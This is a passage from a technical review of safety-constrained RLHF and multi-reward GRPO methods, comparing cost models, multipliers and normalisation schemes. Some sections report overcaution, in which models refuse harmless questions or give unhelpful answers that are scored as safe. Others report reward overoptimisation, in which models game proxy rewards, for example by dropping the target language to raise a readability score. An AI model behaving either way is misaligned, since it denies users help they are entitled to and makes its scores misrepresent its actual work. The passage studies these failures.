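Peng and colleagues prove that, if λ can grow without limit, their objective is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most zero for every response. RePO caps λ, so the theorem doesn't describe the trained model. The usual theory of multipliers doesn't apply either, because it requires that some model be strictly below the limit. Here the limit is zero, and the average of max(0, cost) can't be negative.

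### What the average concealed in the results

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The judge, GPT-4o, rated the safety of each response and chose between the trained model's response and the starting model's. The last column gives the trained model's wins and losses.

| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o | Wins / losses |
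|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 50.78% / 8.72% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 63.17% / 18.22% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 67.64% / 7.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | 43.99% / 23.06% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | 40.70% / 30.81% |
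| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | 65.31% / 9.50% |

Safe RLHF made both models much safer, but the average cost made the improvement look larger than it was. On Llama3.2-3B, the average fell to −6.92. A single response with that cost would have about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, yet the same cost model classified 23% of the responses as unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, the average was −12.50 and 9% of the responses were unsafe.

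GPT-4o judged only 45.91% of the Llama model's responses safe after Safe RLHF. The cost model's figure of 76.74% came from different prompts, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the cost model's error. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while GPT-4o judged responses to 100 prompts from that set and 418 from other safety datasets, which cover physical dangers, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

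Safe RLHF also lowered the helpfulness reward, by 1.20 on Llama3.2-3B and 0.71 on Alpaca-7B. A developer who watched only the cost limit and the win rate would have missed this decline. GPT-4o preferred the trained models to the starting models, but its instructions were to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and detail together and to put harmlessness first. Some of the decline may be desirable, since refusing a harmful request can earn a low helpfulness score.

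RePO had the highest safety rates on both models without lowering reward. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but other settings also differed. On Llama3.2-3B, for example, the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times higher with RePO. On Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with the Beaver-v1 model that Dai and colleagues had released rather than with a new Safe RLHF run.

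In the Llama run, Peng and colleagues kept λ at 1 or above for Safe RLHF, so cost always had at least half of the weight. The remaining unsafe responses therefore can't be explained by λ getting stuck near zero. The minimum on λ probably explains why the average cost ended so far below the limit of 0.

### Averaging before or after removing negative costs

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only violations, but they take the average first:

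penalty = λ × max(0, average cost − d)

Here d is the limit and λ is fixed. If d = 0, the order of the two operations changes the result whenever safe and unsafe responses occur together.

| Costs of two responses | Average cost | max(0, average cost) | Average of max(0, cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 and 5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| −1 and 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −10 and −1 | −5.5 | 0 | 0 |

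In Peng and colleagues' example, the penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* would be zero, so training would not discourage the harmful response. Pandit and colleagues say their method enforces safety on average, not for each response. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst violation. RePO avoids much of this brittleness by averaging the violations, so the worst response counts for more than the others but doesn't determine the whole penalty.

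Their theorem shows that if rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to at least R/ε ensures that the best model under the penalty exceeds the average harm limit by at most ε. The penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 10, for example, λ = 100 keeps average harm no more than 0.1 above the limit. The theorem covers the best possible model, which training may not find. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R.

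Their cost model limits safety compensation in a different way, by scoring each response between 0 and 1, whereas costs in Safe RLHF are unbounded. They also changed the training data because they consider the original cost model too sensitive to keywords. Converted to probabilities of harm, the costs of −10 and 5 become about 0.00005 and 0.993, which average 0.50. A limit of 0.1 on the average would expose the problem, but it would still allow one certainly harmful response in ten if the others scored 0. Bounded scores may also give a weaker training signal, as the plain classifier did in Dai and colleagues' test.

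Human judges compared the new method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred its responses for harmlessness by 677 to 455 and for helpfulness by 602 to 503, with ties on the rest. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, these results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

### High-confidence limits

An average measured on a sample of prompts can also fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts before training and use them to test the finished model. The model passes if

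average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. A model that fails is not released, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

For 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 1,000 test responses, the left-hand side is −0.5 + 0.41 = −0.09, so the model passes. With 400, it is −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14, so the model fails even though its measured average cost is below the limit.

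The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit, assuming that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. This guarantee does not cover individual responses. If half of 1,000 test responses cost −10 and half cost 5, the left-hand side is −2.5 + 0.30 = −2.20, so the model passes comfortably.

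HC-RLHF is stricter during training, when it requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit

K depends on the batch size and the number of test prompts. With batches of 128 and 4,000 test prompts, the published formula gives a K of about 0.5. The example's value is then −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25, which breaks the limit. The model could still meet the limit without changing the harmful responses, by lowering the other half's cost from −10 to −15. The average would become −5 and the standard deviation 10, giving a value of −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0.

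Safe RLHF used safe and unsafe labels to make a cost score of 0 the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues left out those labels and trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses. The test can therefore certify that the average score is below 0, but a score of 0 no longer marks that boundary.

They trained three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on preference data with separate helpfulness and harmfulness labels. In 30 trials with the smallest model at 90% confidence, every model passed the safety test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee but not strong evidence for it, because a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. They also tested five limits on Llama3.2-3B, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while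 Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

These tests showed no sign of a decline in helpfulness or harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 unseen prompts, the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B beat the Safe RLHF version by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness. It also beat the starting model by 87% to 11% and 85% to 7%, respectively. The more obvious drawback is that the developer gets no new model if the safety test fails.

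### Comparing the whole range of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) replaces the average limit with a comparison between the tuned model's costs and the starting model's. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. If the tuned model's cost is no higher at any position, its costs show *first-order stochastic dominance* in the safe direction. The share of responses above any given cost then can't have risen, so the share that the cost model classes as safe can't have fallen. Because the comparison pools all the prompts, the model could still have become worse on one topic and better on another.

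The constraint used in training is weaker than full dominance:

weighted average of max(0, starting cost − tuned cost) ≥ κ

It counts improvements but ignores changes for the worse. In the following example, each model has four responses, all positions have equal weight, and κ is 10, the value Chittepu and colleagues used.

| Position | Starting cost | Tuned cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
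| Lowest | −2 | −42 | 40 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The average improvement is 10, so the tuned model meets the constraint even though its worst response has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues account for this in their proof, which guarantees that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ minus the weighted average deterioration (here, 10 − 6/4 = 8.5). The proof guarantees the full reduction of κ only if no position gets worse. They say the deteriorations usually shrink towards zero as training converges.

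Developers can also weight high-cost positions more heavily. One version of RAD counts only the worst 10%, while others raise the weight gradually. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmfulness preferences. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match κ. The table uses the cost model to measure safety on BeaverTails prompts, the reward model to measure helpfulness, and GPT-4o-mini to assess harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

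| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | Lower |
| RAD, worst 10% only | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |
| RAD, weights rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | Lower |
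| RAD, weights rising as a square | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | Similar |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |

The version that counted only the worst 10% reduced the average cost by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, but its worst responses had lower costs and a larger share of its responses were safe. A developer who chose the model with the lower average cost would have picked the one with more unsafe responses.

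That version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, but the two with weights rising as a square or exponentially were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and nearly as safe as that version. Focusing on harmful responses therefore doesn't always make a model less helpful. The evidence for RAD as a whole is more mixed, because equal weights brought no clear gain in safety and the version centred on the 90th percentile varied widely between seeds. RAD and Safe RLHF also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the differences between them.

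Experiments with simulated robots suggest that stricter safety constraints reduce reward much more in some tasks than in others. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried four families of stricter constraints on a robot moving among dense hazards. Reward fell towards zero, while the worst 10% of runs still averaged more than five times the allowed level of unsafe behaviour. In two tasks where robots had to run without going too fast, however, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results depend on how often the robot can produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. By analogy, a chatbot may lose little helpfulness when a risky question has a useful safe answer, but much more when the only safe response is a refusal.

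## When the harm score is wrong

All these limits on harm depend on a cost model. If its scores are wrong, the multiplier passes the errors on to the language model, even when the update rule works perfectly.

Suppose the limit on average cost is 0 and the cost model scores every response 2 points too low:

1. The language model's true average cost is 1, which breaks the limit, but the measured average is −1.
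2. The constraint appears satisfied, so λ falls.
3. Training gives more weight to reward, and the model becomes more harmful.
4. The measured average settles at 0. The true average is now 2.

If every harm score is 2 points too high, a true average of −1 is measured as 1, which is above the limit of 0, so λ rises. The model ends with a true average of −2 and loses some helpfulness in exchange for an unintended safety margin.

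If the harm scores were all too high or too low by the same amount, the error wouldn't matter with a fixed weight, because it wouldn't change how one response compares with another, and PPO learns only from such comparisons. The multiplier makes the absolute level of the scores important. A stricter limit, such as the −3 in Safe RLHF's later rounds, helps offset scores that are too low but worsens the damage from scores that are too high.

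Real errors in the harm score vary between responses, and this variation has two effects. Suppose the model can either answer a question, for a reward of 2, or refuse, for a reward of −1 and a cost of −4. Training favours whichever response has the higher reward − λ × cost.

| Answer | True cost | Score | Refusal should win above | Refusal does win above | Effect of the error on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
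| Harmful but inoffensively worded | 3 | −3 | λ = 0.43 | λ = 3 | Lowers it |
| Harmless but alarmingly worded | −3 | 3 | λ = 3 | λ = 0.43 | Raises it |

In the first row, the model needs a larger λ to learn to refuse, but the same error makes λ smaller. In the second row, a small λ is enough to teach the model to refuse a harmless question, and the error makes λ larger.

### Comparisons and safety labels

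Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model learns to score harmless responses too high. Even when two responses are both harmless, annotators rank one as more harmful, which pushes that response's score up. Its safety label pushes the score back down, but comparisons can outnumber labels, because k responses to a prompt have k labels and form k(k−1)/2 pairs. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt. With three responses the two counts are equal, but five responses give ten comparisons and only five labels.

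Pandit and colleagues' counterexample has a very safe response with a fixed cost of −0.9 and a second response that annotators label safe but always rank as more harmful than the first. Let c be the cost of the second response. With N comparisons and K labels, training minimises

−N × ln σ(c + 0.9) − K × ln σ(−c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The first term favours a higher c and the second a lower one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

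N/K = σ(c) × (1 + e^(c + 0.9))

At c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 2. This matches N/K for five responses (10/5 = 2), so the second response gets a cost of about 0.1. The cost model therefore gives it a 52% chance of being harmful, although annotators labelled it safe.

However, this result depends on how the example counts labels. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, every comparison comes with safety labels for both responses, so the number of labels grows as fast as the number of comparisons. N/K is then 1 and the solution is c = −0.45, which still counts as safe. The example also applies all ten comparisons to the second response, though that response would take part in only four.

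Adding more responses would not change this conclusion if the rankings agree with the labels and the cost model can score each response freely. When a response's score c is 0, each label pushes it down with a force of 0.5, while each comparison with a safer response of negative cost pushes it up with a force of less than 0.5. A real cost model can still make mistakes because it uses one network to score everything, but the counting argument doesn't prove that these mistakes are inevitable.

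### Keywords and conflicting test results

Pandit and colleagues also give examples of harmless responses with high scores. Human reviewers judged all four of these safe.

| Response | Safe RLHF's cost model | Pandit and colleagues' cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a novelist that a character can't pick a lock without a lockpick | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Refuses to help obtain government data, calling social engineering dangerous and unethical | 0.70 | 0.35 |
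| Explains how deepfakes work and how to detect them | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Explains how forensic investigators detect poison | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Safe RLHF's scores fall on the harmful side of the boundary whether they are costs (boundary 0) or probabilities (boundary 0.5). Pandit and colleagues blame these scores on sensitivity to words such as "lock picking", "dangerous" and "unethical". If they are right, training could penalise a refusal for explaining why the request is dangerous. Rescoring the same responses with those words replaced would test this explanation.

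They then used both cost models to score Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts from their own test set. Safe RLHF's cost model classed 94 as safe, and theirs classed 786. Human experts confirmed 86 of the 94 and 714 of the 786, so Safe RLHF's cost model must have flagged at least 628 safe responses as harmful. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, Safe RLHF's model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 57.8%, compared with 53.4% for labelling every response harmful.

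These results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Dai and colleagues reported a safety classification accuracy of 95.62% in the first round of Safe RLHF, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. In the GAPO experiments, which used Safe RLHF's cost model, 69.2% of the starting model's responses scored as harmless. If the cost model flagged nine in ten safe responses, at most about a tenth of responses could have scored as harmless. Differences in the prompts, their format or the conversion of the scores might explain the gap, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they do.

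Pandit and colleagues built both the rival cost model and the test set, which also limits what their comparison can show. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of their roughly 3,680 examples. Under their rule, a response was unsafe if it contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intention. They trained their model on 2,500 of the examples and kept the rest for testing, so the test favours a model that has learned this definition of harm.

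A more informative experiment kept Safe RLHF's multiplier and replaced only the cost model. Human evaluators judged the resulting language models on the team's own prompts and on JailbreakBench, an external set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

| Prompts | Cost model used in training | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Safe RLHF's | 57.0% | 47.0% |
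| JailbreakBench | Pandit and colleagues' | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Team's own | Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Team's own | Pandit and colleagues' | 75.3% | 65.6% |

WildGuard, an external safety classifier, showed a similar improvement on JailbreakBench, from 53.0% to 68.0% of responses rated safe. The choice of cost model therefore mattered even though the multiplier rule stayed the same.

The language model trained with the new cost model gave unsafe responses to 43% of the JailbreakBench prompts, which is surprising because a cost model that flags almost everything should raise λ and make the language model refuse too much. Perhaps the cost model's scores separated harmful and harmless responses so poorly that the language model could not learn the difference even with a large λ. The evidence of too much caution is also mixed. With the new cost model, the share of safe responses that were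 unhelpful fell from 18% to 9% on JailbreakBench but rose from 8% to 13% on the team's own prompts.

### Why errors matter more as the model gets safer

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round and tested it on different data, so their accuracy figures do not show that a cost model deteriorated between the first and second rounds. The later data included red-teaming prompts and responses from a safer language model, which were probably harder to classify.

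A cost model with an accuracy of about 86% could still cause problems in a late round. Suppose 2.5% of a language model's responses are harmful, about the same share as for Beaver-v3, and the cost model classifies 86% of both harmful and harmless responses correctly. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag about 21 of the 25 harmful ones and 137 of the 975 harmless ones, so most of the responses that training treated as violations would be harmless.

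### Proxy points

A score that is accurate at first can also become unreliable as training changes the model's responses. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation moves a language model towards responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data, which the evaluator scores less reliably.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without the expense of collecting human ratings. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model, the *proxy*, on the gold model's labels. Researchers can then train a language model on the proxy's score and measure how the gold score changes.

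Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the question to several rewards at once. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged other measures of the text's quality and diversity as a stand-in for human judgement.

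When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell. They called the turning point the reward's *proxy point*. Beyond it, the replies get worse as the reward rises, so a developer who watched only the reward would mistake the decline for progress.

The proxy points also depend on each other. Suppose two rewards, a and b, both rise when replies get longer, and true quality is

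Q = a + b − a² − b² − ab

Quality peaks at a = 0.5 when b = 0, and at b = 0.5 when a = 0. If training raises both rewards to 0.5, however, Q is only 0.25. The best combination is a = b = 1/3, where Q is 0.33, because the last term counts the damage that the two rewards do together. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. They located this pair by fitting a surface to the results, so it was a prediction, not a result from any single run.

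Different proxy points also make it hard to choose when to stop training, since one reward may pass its point before another reaches its own. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used constraints to keep each reward at a target. One version keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each average reward to equal its target. Each reward's weight follows the traditional multiplier rule, rising while the reward is too low and falling while it is too high, but it can also become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. Another version requires each reward only to reach its target or exceed it. Its weights cannot fall below zero, so a reward can pass its proxy point as training improves the others. Safe RLHF has the same problem with helpfulness, because it sets no target to stop the helpfulness reward from rising too far.

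In their experiments, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the constraints improved the evaluation score. They first needed several training runs to find the proxy points, then developed a method that searches for them during a single run. Both approaches require regular checks against the true measure of quality.

### A later test of constrained rewards

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on a larger language model, Alpaca-7B. Their gold reward model had eight billion parameters, and they trained proxies of three smaller sizes. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Training was also unstable, as is typical with multipliers.

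While the score stays at its target, the model can move from good responses to bad ones that earn the same score, and the constraint will appear satisfied throughout. Dai, Chen and colleagues concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold.

They also found that the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when responses contained only word choices that the reward model's training data supported. When responses included unsupported choices, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Responses with unsupported choices became more common as training continued. Their method discourages these choices, and it kept the gold reward rising with all three proxies.

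This replication used one reward instead of two, so it was not exact and did not test how proxy points interact. It also relied on a gold model, whose judgements are more consistent than people's. Not every score fails this way. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, points out that a better score can accompany improvement, stagnation or decline in the real objective, so developers have to measure the relationship in each case.

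### Refusals that count as safe

Even a perfectly accurate harm score doesn't penalize unnecessary refusals, because they score as harmless. In Safe RLHF, only the helpfulness reward discourages these refusals, and its relative weight falls as λ rises.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model scores the lock-picking response as safe, and human reviewers agreed, but the response advises a novelist who wanted a realistic jailbreak scene to have the character call a locksmith. Another response, from the language model trained with their full method, also counts as safe, although it falsely claims that laundering money through a business is impossible because it is illegal.

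Too large a weight can have the same effect across many prompts. When Pandit and colleagues trained a model with a fixed weight of 30 on harm, instead of the 20 in their main runs, all its responses to their test prompts scored as safe. But many scored low on helpfulness despite the team's more accurate cost model, and the team concluded that the penalty was suppressing safe and potentially useful answers.

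More safety data can also make a model less useful. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "truly safe" model, which understands why a request is dangerous, from an "overly safe" one, which simply refuses more. For example, an overly safe model may refuse a harmless question about acetaminophen, a common painkiller, because the name resembles acetomorphine, another name for heroin.

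The team trained two models with DPO on about 260,000 general examples and varying numbers of safety examples. They also tried their own method, which uses 14,000 selected safety examples and concentrates training on the most relevant parts of each response. The table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4 judged safe, and the average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

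| Training | Llama-3-8B: safety | Llama-3-8B: benchmarks | Qwen2-7B: safety | Qwen2-7B: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.4% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 79.5% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 97.2% | 67.3% | 95.3% | 79.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 99.3% | 59.8% | 98.2% | 71.0% |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 98.2% | 67.9% | 97.1% | 80.4% |

With 60,000 safety examples, both models had their highest safety scores and their lowest benchmark scores. A developer choosing by the BeaverTails score would have picked a model that had lost 7.5 points on the benchmarks in one case and 8.5 in the other. Tan and colleagues' method gained nearly as much on BeaverTails without these losses, so they were avoidable. It also did much better on 10,000 difficult prompts from the team's own search app, where the Llama model's safety score was 90.2%, compared with 77.6% after DPO with 60,000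 safety examples.

These experiments didn't use a multiplier, so they show what a safety score can miss rather than a failure of automatic balancing. Tan and colleagues associate the lost helpfulness with excessive refusals, but benchmark accuracy doesn't measure refusals directly. Few questions about maths, reading or common sense sound dangerous, so the models may instead have lost some of their earlier abilities. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would distinguish between the two explanations.

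## Summed rewards in GRPO: translation, tool use and length limits

Developers usually apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to the sum of several rewards, so each reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies across responses.

### How a reward's spread becomes its weight

For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets a total reward R. Its advantage is

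A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four responses have total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that in a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

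(σ_i² + sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards) / (σ_i × σ)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just σ_i/σ. With two such rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.10. The correlations with the advantage are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first reward even though both have a weight of 1.

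If the rewards conflict, training can even lower the first one. For example, if the correlation between them is −0.5, the formula gives −0.33 for the first reward, so responses with high advantages tend to score badly on it. The result proved by Lu and Jiang implies that a small update would then make that objective worse. In this example, that happens whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −1/5.

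The spread of a yes-or-no reward is largest when half of the responses earn it, and zero when all or none do. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the covariances between rewards also enter the denominator of the advantage, so a weak correlation involving a large-scale reward can change the advantages more than a strong correlation between two small-scale ones.

### Normalising each reward separately

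Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. If two rewards have a correlation of ρ, each then has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, whatever their original spreads. This is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.50 when ρ is −0.5, so neither reward has a negative influence.

That protection can fail with three or more rewards. If two rewards are identical and a third has a correlation of −0.6 with both, the third reward's correlation with the advantage has the same sign as 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training would push the third reward down.

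In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe a similar method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It also normalises each reward within the group, but then multiplies the result by a weight that the developer chooses. Finally, it rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

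### Translations that became easier to read and less accurate

Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about three billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score that measures fidelity to the source text by comparing a translation with a reference translation. The other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting models, taking both accuracy and readability into account.

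| Model | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Sum | Win rate against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, start | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B, start | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | – |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, start | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | – |
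| GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |

GRPO produced the highest summed reward on all three models but lowered accuracy on each. A developer who watched only the sum would have missed these declines.

The difference in spread between the two rewards helps to explain this. Across the test texts, the Llama model's readability scores varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as its accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. GRPO depends on the spread among responses to a single prompt, which was also consistently larger for readability in the Sarashina training run. Ichihara and colleagues found that the two rewards were negatively correlated when they trained with MO-GRPO. If one reward varies three times as much as the other, a correlation below −1/3 is enough for GRPO to push down the less variable reward.

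The Llama model stopped writing in Japanese, which let it avoid difficult Japanese words. In one example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability. That response still scored 0.57 on BLEURT, which suggests that the fall in average BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60 understated the damage.

In the English–Chinese runs, the BLEURT score greatly understated the failure. GRPO lowered the Llama model's score only modestly, from 0.69 to 0.62, but the share of output in languages other than Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. With MO-GRPO, that share fell to 5.6%. An automatic language detector was enough to reveal the problem.

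When the team added a large penalty for non-Chinese output to the readability reward, only 1.2% of the GRPO model's output was in the wrong language, and its win rate against the starting model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74.0%. Closing this loophole in the reward therefore removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage, but developers can only do so if they know the loophole exists.

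On Sarashina, the judge preferred the GRPO model's translations 66% of the time despite their lower accuracy. A developer who had seen both scores might reasonably accept that trade, especially for readers who need simple text. The win rate can't show the trade because, like the summed reward, it combines the two qualities into one number. It revealed the failure on Llama but not on Sarashina or Qwen. Ichihara and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the translations, so it isn't clear how readers would have judged them.

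Whether accuracy fell also depended on the setup. On Sarashina, GRPO raised accuracy slightly to 0.67 with two responses per prompt but lowered it to 0.64 with six. A larger Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, produced more readable output under GRPO without losing accuracy.

### When different rewards give the same advantage

Liu and colleagues found a different problem with normalising the total. Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn two yes-or-no rewards.

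| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response scores higher on one reward or on both. Liu and colleagues call this *collapse*. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages when the better response scores higher on both.

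Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) show in *BalCapRL* that the problem also affects continuous rewards, which they used to train models to describe images. With the other responses held fixed, a response that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for fluency gets the same GRPO advantage as one that scores 0.6 for both. This is not a fault if the sum reflects the developer's priorities, because two responses with the same sum should then get the same advantage.

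Separate normalisation doesn't always recover the lost information either. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They say their method would produce non-zero advantages, but the second reward is always one minus the first, so the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally.

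### Tool use without the required format

The NVIDIA team compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use external tools. The format reward was 1 if the model put its reasoning, tool calls and final response into marked sections in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured whether it chose the right tools and settings. The results are averages over five runs on a public benchmark of tool use.

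| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The third method, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Other researchers had introduced it to correct a bias related to question difficulty. Here it raised accuracy almost as much as ordinary GRPO did, but the model stopped using the correct format entirely. This was mainly a failure to learn, since the starting model rarely used the format anyway, but anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed it.

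Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the arithmetic suggests a more specific explanation. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both rewards equally within a prompt, so it can't change their relative influence there, but it does change how much each prompt counts. If the responses to one prompt differ only in format, their total rewards differ by at most 1, while the correctness scores on another prompt may differ by several points. Division makes the advantages on the two prompts similar in size. Without it, the advantages are much smaller on the prompts from which the model could learn the format.

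### A length limit that cost accuracy on hard problems

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so developers reward them for being brief. Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition maths with two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. The share of responses over the limit is in brackets.

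| Model | Start | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
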